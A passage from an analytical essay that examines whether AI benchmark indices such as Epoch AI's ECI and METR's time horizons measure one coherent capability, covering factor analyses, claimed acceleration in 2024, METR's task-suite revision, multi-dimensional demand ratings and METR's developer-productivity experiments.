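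The last group has only four models, so the drop to 64% suggests a change but does not establish one. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still explain roughly 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer compared the larger groups with randomly shuffled scores but could not do so for this one, and he calls its result descriptive. Test ceilings may also have contributed to the drop. When the best models all score above 90% on a test, most of the remaining differences may be noise, which lowers the correlations even if one ability still underlies the scores.

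A comparison with five benchmarks is somewhat better. Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and had seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between those periods, but parallel analysis kept only one factor in both. The general factor also remained after he removed the linear time trend from the scores of all 19 models with complete data. All ten correlations between tests stayed positive, and the first component explained 77% of the variance. Models that scored well for their date on one test therefore tended to do so on the others.

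The share also falls when the models in a group are closer together in ability, so a smaller share does not by itself show a failure of invariance. The loadings are more relevant, and they barely changed on the four-benchmark set. As Krakauer added models in order of release, each test's weight in the first component stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. But the early models stay in the data throughout, so they could mask a recent change.

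Adding one model, DeepSeek V3, turned the first component by 6.4 degrees when GPQA Diamond was included. This is a small turn, since a component with nothing in common with the first would be 90 degrees away. Krakauer nevertheless treats this "great rotation" as his most consequential result and as a change in what general intelligence means for AI. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turned the component by 5.6 degrees, so most of the effect may come from a single unusual model.

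Krakauer also finds that most correlations left after removing the first component are negative, and infers that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the method itself produces negative correlations. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing their weighted total leaves each model with remainders that nearly sum to zero, so a model with positive remainders on some tests must have negative ones on others. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation is −0.25, and his average was −0.24.

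### Linking school tests across ages

Education researchers have a similar problem when they measure children's progress over many years. No single test suits both a seven-year-old and a fifteen-year-old, so each age group takes its own test, and neighbouring tests share some questions. Results on the shared questions show how far apart the two groups are. In a procedure called vertical scaling, researchers repeat this comparison for each pair of neighbouring age groups to put all the tests on one scale.

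The result depends on which questions the tests share. Suppose ten-year-olds are 0.5 units ahead of nine-year-olds at reading charts and 1.5 units ahead at fractions, which their school has just taught them. A link based on fractions would show three times as much growth as one based on charts. Each link may be accurate for its own topic, but no single number describes how much the children have improved at "mathematics". Errors also add up along the chain of tests, and the subject changes as algebra replaces arithmetic.

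Lewis compares the ECI to this procedure. He notes that the choice of statistical method can stretch or shrink the scale at higher ages, so the same children's progress can seem to speed up or slow down, and there is little to show which method is right. School testers may also have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks. AI researchers do have the advantage that they can give a new test to an old model, as long as it is still available, whereas school testers can't go back and give a new test to a fifteen-year-old at age seven.

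### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the frontier of the ECI began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The analysis took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, and compared how well their scores fit a single straight line and two lines that join at a break. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. METR's time horizons showed a similar but smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

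For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, researchers made a more demanding test with four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2

They fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of results. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Progress accelerated on the first three measures but not on WeirdML V2. Across those three, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and then growing two to three times as fast.

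Lewis thinks a change in the tests could explain much of this. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Adding these tests could tilt the ECI towards skills that were improving quickly, as in the example of coding and vision. He also finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so they separate models more sharply.

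Steeper slopes alone shouldn't create a false acceleration in the ECI, because its formula gives each benchmark its own slope. Lewis accepts this, though he worries that newer benchmarks may have differently shaped curves. But the fit he examined includes a penalty that pulls all the slopes towards zero. Without the penalty, the newer slopes are about twice as steep as the older ones. If the true ratio is about two and the fit uses 1.5, the fit would exaggerate gaps between models on the newer benchmarks by about a third relative to the older ones. As a rough guide, correcting for this would reduce Epoch's speed-up from 1.85 times to about 1.4, so the penalty could explain part of the acceleration but probably not all of it.

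He makes a different argument about time horizons. METR's suite combines very short tasks (SWAA) with longer ones (HCAST), and its formula has no separate slope for each set. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because they require many steps in a row. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on 20-step tasks rises from 12% to 36%.

Suppose ability rises by one unit every year, and each unit adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success on short tasks and 1 on long tasks. An analyst who assumed a slope of 0.75 for both would report gains of 0.67 units a year while models were mastering the short tasks and 1.33 units a year afterwards, so the rate of progress would seem to double when models moved on to long tasks. If a similar distortion arises in the ECI where newer benchmarks replace older ones, both measures could show the same artefact, and their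 agreement would not be independent evidence of an acceleration.

Lewis finds that the trend in METR's raw scores bends at about 25%, near the point where the short tasks run out. He also thinks a difference in slopes explains why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls when its failures on short tasks are changed to successes. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a substantial fall only for that model, probably because it was closest to the upper end of the suite. Occasional slips on trivial tasks would also produce such a fall. Dropping the SWAA tasks changed horizons by less than 10%.

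The timing also fits poorly with Lewis's explanation. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, a version of GPT-3.5 scores 21% on average, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 36%. The best models had therefore passed the join about a year and a half before the break in October 2024. The join might still distort a trend fitted across the whole period, but it doesn't readily explain why progress would speed up so long afterwards.

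WeirdML V2 fits both accounts. Lewis notes that its slope is low, so on his theory it shouldn't show the artefact. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on its unusual rules, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it may be too short to reveal a break.

A few reanalyses could settle most of the dispute. For METR's data, researchers could give each task, or at least each set of tasks, its own slope and see whether the acceleration remains. METR lists task-specific slopes among the changes it did not attempt in its March 2026 note. For the ECI, researchers could use the same benchmarks to test models from before and after reasoning models appeared, keep the mix of subjects fixed, and check for DIF between the two groups. If the new mathematics and coding tests were much easier for reasoning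 models than for other models with equal scores elsewhere, a shift towards those subjects would explain at least some of the acceleration. If reasoning models improved just as much in other subjects, the acceleration would be general.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that show acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. Progress could have accelerated in those subjects and continued at its old pace elsewhere. The acceleration would then be real, but its size in a general index would depend on how much weight the index gave those subjects.

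### What happened when METR changed its tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) allows a more direct check of invariance, because METR measured some of the same models on two versions of its task suite. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. If the scale were invariant, each model's horizon would be about the same on both versions.

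| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

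The seven models stayed in the same order, but the ratios between their horizons changed. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November version of GPT-4 on the old suite (four doublings) and 59 times on the new one (nearly six). The horizons of the two oldest models fell while those of all the newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. This was more than a change of unit, which would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor.

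METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. The old and new estimates use overlapping but not identical sets of models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. The others were no longer available, would have needed different software, or were too far behind the frontier to matter. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

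METR also changed the software that runs the tests and checked how much this affected the results. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizons with the old and new software. METR concludes that the change of tasks and random variation between runs explain most of the differences. A result from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 supports this. METR ran it on the new tasks with the old software, and its horizon still fell by 35%.

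Most of the new estimates fall within the old 95% intervals, but this is weak evidence that the scale kept its meaning. Those intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in the new suite were also in the old one. Replacing only some of the tasks should move the horizons much less than replacing all of them. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts a slight change in the quantity it estimates in exchange for a better suite.

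The change is small compared with the growth in horizons since 2023, which amounts to more than six doublings on the new suite. It matters more for claims about acceleration, because changing some of the tasks shortened the recent doubling time by about a fifth, and the acceleration that Epoch found in METR's older data was only 40%.

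## Does a single number predict performance it was not built from?

A measure whose meaning shifts a little when the tests change can still be useful if it predicts results that weren't used to build it. Predictive power and coherence are separate properties, and a measure can have one without the other. A credit score combines a person's repayment record, debts and years of borrowing, which are not amounts of one thing, yet it predicts defaults well enough for banks to use it in lending decisions. Height is a single quantity with a true zero, but it predicts almost nothing about whether someone will repay a loan.

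Prediction can still provide evidence about coherence if the test compares one number with several. If a single quantity lay behind all benchmark scores, then once we had a good estimate of it, adding a second or third number per model from the existing scores would not improve predictions for a new benchmark.

### Two tests on one leaderboard

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, ran this comparison and a factor analysis on the same scores. The scores come from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers under the same conditions. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how much it reasons. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

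Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers jobs done by typing commands into a computer. The AI uses software tools to help a simulated customer in τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The other eight test skills such as answering science questions, writing scientific code, handling long documents and following instructions. Zhu wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure anything that a general score does not.

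The structural test gave no sign that they do, since parallel analysis kept only one factor. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, while the next was 0.91, below the 1.57 that random scores could produce. A single factor holds all the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was. It held 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in it. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the first factor's share to 59.6%, and parallel analysis still kept only one factor.

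Even a looser, three-factor solution of the date-adjusted scores doesn't separate the economic benchmarks from the others. All four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, but so did a harder version of Terminal-Bench and a general-knowledge test that penalises invented answers, both of which Zhu had classed as non-economic.

Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. To do this, Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five groups, learned the relationship from four and predicted the scores of the fifth. Zhu recalculated the factors each time so that no configuration influenced the factors used to predict its own score.

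| What the prediction used | Typical error, in standard deviations | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven scores | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven scores | 0.433 | 81% |

Predictions from three factors had a squared error 0.037 lower than predictions from the single average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Zhu had rescaled every benchmark to a variance of 1, so the gain is 3.7% of the variance. The gain was nearly the same (0.038) when each model appeared only once, and two, four or five factors also predicted better than the average. One number therefore predicts most of what can be predicted, though adding a few more improves the predictions slightly.

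That result depends on the prediction method. The 0.037 comes from ridge regression, which adds up the inputs with a weight for each, and another linear method gave 0.036. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into branches by whether an input is above some threshold. With these, three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks, by 0.23 and 0.18 in squared error. Zhu trusts the linear methods more because they had smaller errors with either the three factors or the average as input, and 96 configurations are few for a tree to learn from. That preference is reasonable, but the evidence for extra dimensions would be stronger if it didn't depend on the choice of method.

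### How both verdicts can hold

The predictive test can detect a second factor that is too small for the structural test to detect. Suppose a second skill accounted for 10% of the variance in each of the four economic benchmarks. Its total would be 0.4 of one benchmark's variance, which is below parallel analysis's threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis would discard it. But if general capability explained 77% of the variance in each benchmark, an accurate estimate of the second skill could remove more than two-fifths of the remaining error.

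The extra structure isn't limited to the economic benchmarks. When Zhu predicted the eight other benchmarks in the same way, three factors beat the average by slightly more, 0.048, and did better on seven of the eight. The tests therefore differ on how many dimensions the whole set of benchmarks has. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would be a stricter test of whether they measure something the other benchmarks don't.

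Better prediction from several factors doesn't prove that there are several abilities. The average gives every benchmark equal weight, whereas a regression on three factors can weight some benchmarks more than others, and a single number with better weights might predict just as well. The choice of single number matters, since Zhu's first factor explained 11% of the variance, while the plain average explained 77%.

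Curved relationships could also create a gain. A single ability can look like several factors when some tests are much harder than others, and several of these benchmarks have scores bunched near zero. When Zhu converted percentages to log-odds, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 91.8%, so some of the apparent extra structure probably came from the percentage scale. Zhu does not report the predictive test on log-odds, so we don't know how much of the 0.037 gain would remain.

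### The hypotheses that failed

Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. The second had two parts.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | Supported |
| Removing date weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Failed |
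| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | None kept | Failed |
| Several factors predict economic scores better | Interval above zero, and most of the four benchmarks agree | 0.037; three of four clearly agree | Supported with linear methods |

The hypothesis missed its threshold by a tenth of a point, which means little. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, and the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns, as Zhu acknowledges. The original plan was also to count each model once, and by that count the share fell by 24.1 points and the hypothesis would have passed. The failure to find an economic factor is more informative, though with 96 configurations it rules out only a large factor.

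Fixing the hypotheses in advance protects the predictive result less, because the plan didn't name a prediction method and the conclusion changes with the method. Zhu deposited the plan publicly only afterwards. File records show that Zhu saved it 59 minutes before capturing the data, but they are weaker evidence than a public registration made at the time.

### Rating tasks on separate demands

Zhu's factors come from the scores, so they would change with a different set of models or benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, chose their dimensions first. They wrote guides for rating any question on 18 demands, from 0 (not needed at all) to 5 or more. Eleven are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people think, and five are fields of knowledge. The last two are how unusual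 a question is and how much work it contains, which matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one. A further rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rating guides to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers compared samples of its ratings with people's ratings.

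They then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on each demand is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. This is much like a 50% time horizon, but it is measured in ratings instead of minutes, and each model gets 18 scores, one for each demand.

A single number can lose information needed to predict performance, as an example in the paper shows. A model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four demands, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. Comparing averages predicts success, because the model's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25. Comparing the model with the question on each demand predicts failure, because the question requires a 4 on the second demand and the model has a 2.

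The models had different strengths. Very large models were strongest in abilities that depend on knowledge. Models trained to reason at length gained most in logic, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, and even small ones showed some of these gains. A small reasoning model can therefore be better than a large ordinary one on some demands and worse on others, which a single ranking cannot represent.

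Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model to forecast whether it would answer a question correctly, based on the question's 19 ratings. They measured the predictors' accuracy with the AUROC, which is the probability that a question the model got right receives a higher forecast than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The two main alternatives made predictions from the question's text, one using a fine-tuned language model and the other using numerical summaries of the words.

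| Questions held back from training | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word summaries | Model's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The ratings' advantage was clearest on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on random questions. On new benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.83, and that of OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, was 0.71.

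The last column is a weak baseline for a one-dimensional measure. A model's average accuracy predicts the same chance of success on every question, so it can't rank the questions, and neither can any other score that describes only the model. The ECI's formula and METR's both use the task's difficulty as well as the model's number. Beating average accuracy shows that the differences between questions matter, but not that they vary along more than one dimension.

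Simpler predictors are better evidence on that point. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried logistic regression, which multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. This reduces all 19 ratings to one total for each question, yet the AUROC fell only to 0.80 on random questions, 0.78 on new tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. Much of the predictive power could therefore come from something like overall difficulty. But each model had its own weights, so the totals may rank the questions differently for different models. A direct test of a common difficulty scale would be to fit one set of weights for all the models and measure how much accuracy is lost.

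Some of the predictive power has little to do with ability. A predictor that used only how unusual, long and guessable each question was reached 0.74 on random questions and 0.64 on new benchmarks. These features predict success because they reflect how people built the tests, such as whether they offered multiple-choice answers.

### Time horizons and the speed of software developers

Benchmarks resemble each other, so predicting one from others is easier than predicting what happens when people use AI at work. METR has measured such an outcome in software, the field of most of its time-horizon tasks. In a trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on software projects, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. According to Domenic, a participant who maintains a browser engine written in JavaScript, the 246 tasks took 19% longer with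 AI, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 40%. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had sped them up, so their impressions are a poor substitute for timing them.

METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Among those who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI. Among new recruits the saving was 4%. Both intervals include no effect. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the results would be:

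| Study | Time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 71 minutes | 61 to 84 minutes |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 49 minutes | 37 to 65 minutes |
| Second experiment, new recruits | 58 minutes | 51 to 65 minutes |

Time horizons grew far more, by about sixfold in the nine months after METR published the method in March 2025, according to METR. The horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. Dubach contrasts the 12-hour figure with flat productivity.

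The horizon and the measured effect of AI moved in the same direction, but two dates are too few to establish that one predicts the other. Any measure of AI that rose during 2025 would have matched the effect equally well, including the number of models on the market. A real test would need to compare the horizon with other predictors, such as the ECI or release date, across many models.

### Missing tasks and reluctant developers

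The second experiment probably understates the benefit. In a survey by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. It saves 15% overall, but if the developer holds back those three, the experiment shows no saving. Some developers also declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably excluded many of its heaviest users.

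The problem grows as AI improves, because there are more tasks that developers refuse to do by hand. The measured effect could stay flat while the real one rose. METR thinks the true benefit is larger than its estimate and larger than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). Bowley warns against treating the 18% as a finding. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, tried to allow for differences between tasks and developers. It got a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately tilted towards high values.

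### Why capability and time saved can come apart

Even a perfectly coherent time horizon wouldn't convert directly into time saved, because people have to instruct the AI and check its work. Take a two-hour task that the developer does from scratch if the AI fails, and an AI with the slope of 0.6 used in the earlier examples. A horizon of one hour then gives a 35% chance of success, and a horizon of 12 hours gives 82%. The developer's average working time depends as much on the checking as on the AI:

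| Time to instruct and check | With a 1-hour horizon | With a 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 108 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 70 minutes | 148 minutes | 91 minutes |

The weaker AI saves the developer time when checking is quick, but makes the developer 23% slower when checking is slow. The stronger AI makes the developer 24% faster with slow checking. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a twelvefold increase in one quantity can turn a slowdown into a moderate gain even when the measure is coherent. METR adds that a more capable AI may need fewer corrections but fail in more complicated ways, so each correction takes longer. Some tasks are worth giving to the AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

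Familiarity with the code may explain part of the slowdown in 2025. METR's horizons measure tasks by how long they take someone new to a project. If the ratio METR found on its own code applies, a task that takes a newcomer an hour takes a maintainer about 3 to 12 minutes. An AI with a one-hour horizon would then save a maintainer at most that much time on a task, and writing the instructions could easily take as long.

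Adoption takes time too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant could not recall whether they had used agents, which carry out many steps on their own, at the start of the first trial. A few months later, with newer models, they found it much harder to believe that AI was slowing them down. The effect may be smaller still across a whole company. Dubach cites monitoring of 250,000 developers in which the median developer wrote code for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a working week. Halving that time would free only about 5% of the week.

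Incoherence is another possible reason. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have clear criteria for success, whereas work on a large project also requires knowing its history and what other people will accept. If this knowledge depends on separate skills that have improved more slowly, the time horizon would overstate progress on such work.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning AIs with different horizons to developers' tasks and paying developers enough to submit even the tasks they would hate to do by hand. METR suggests recording screens or collecting code-editor logs to learn how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. If a longer horizon still saved time on some kinds of programming but not others after researchers accounted for that time, incoherence would be the more likely explanation.
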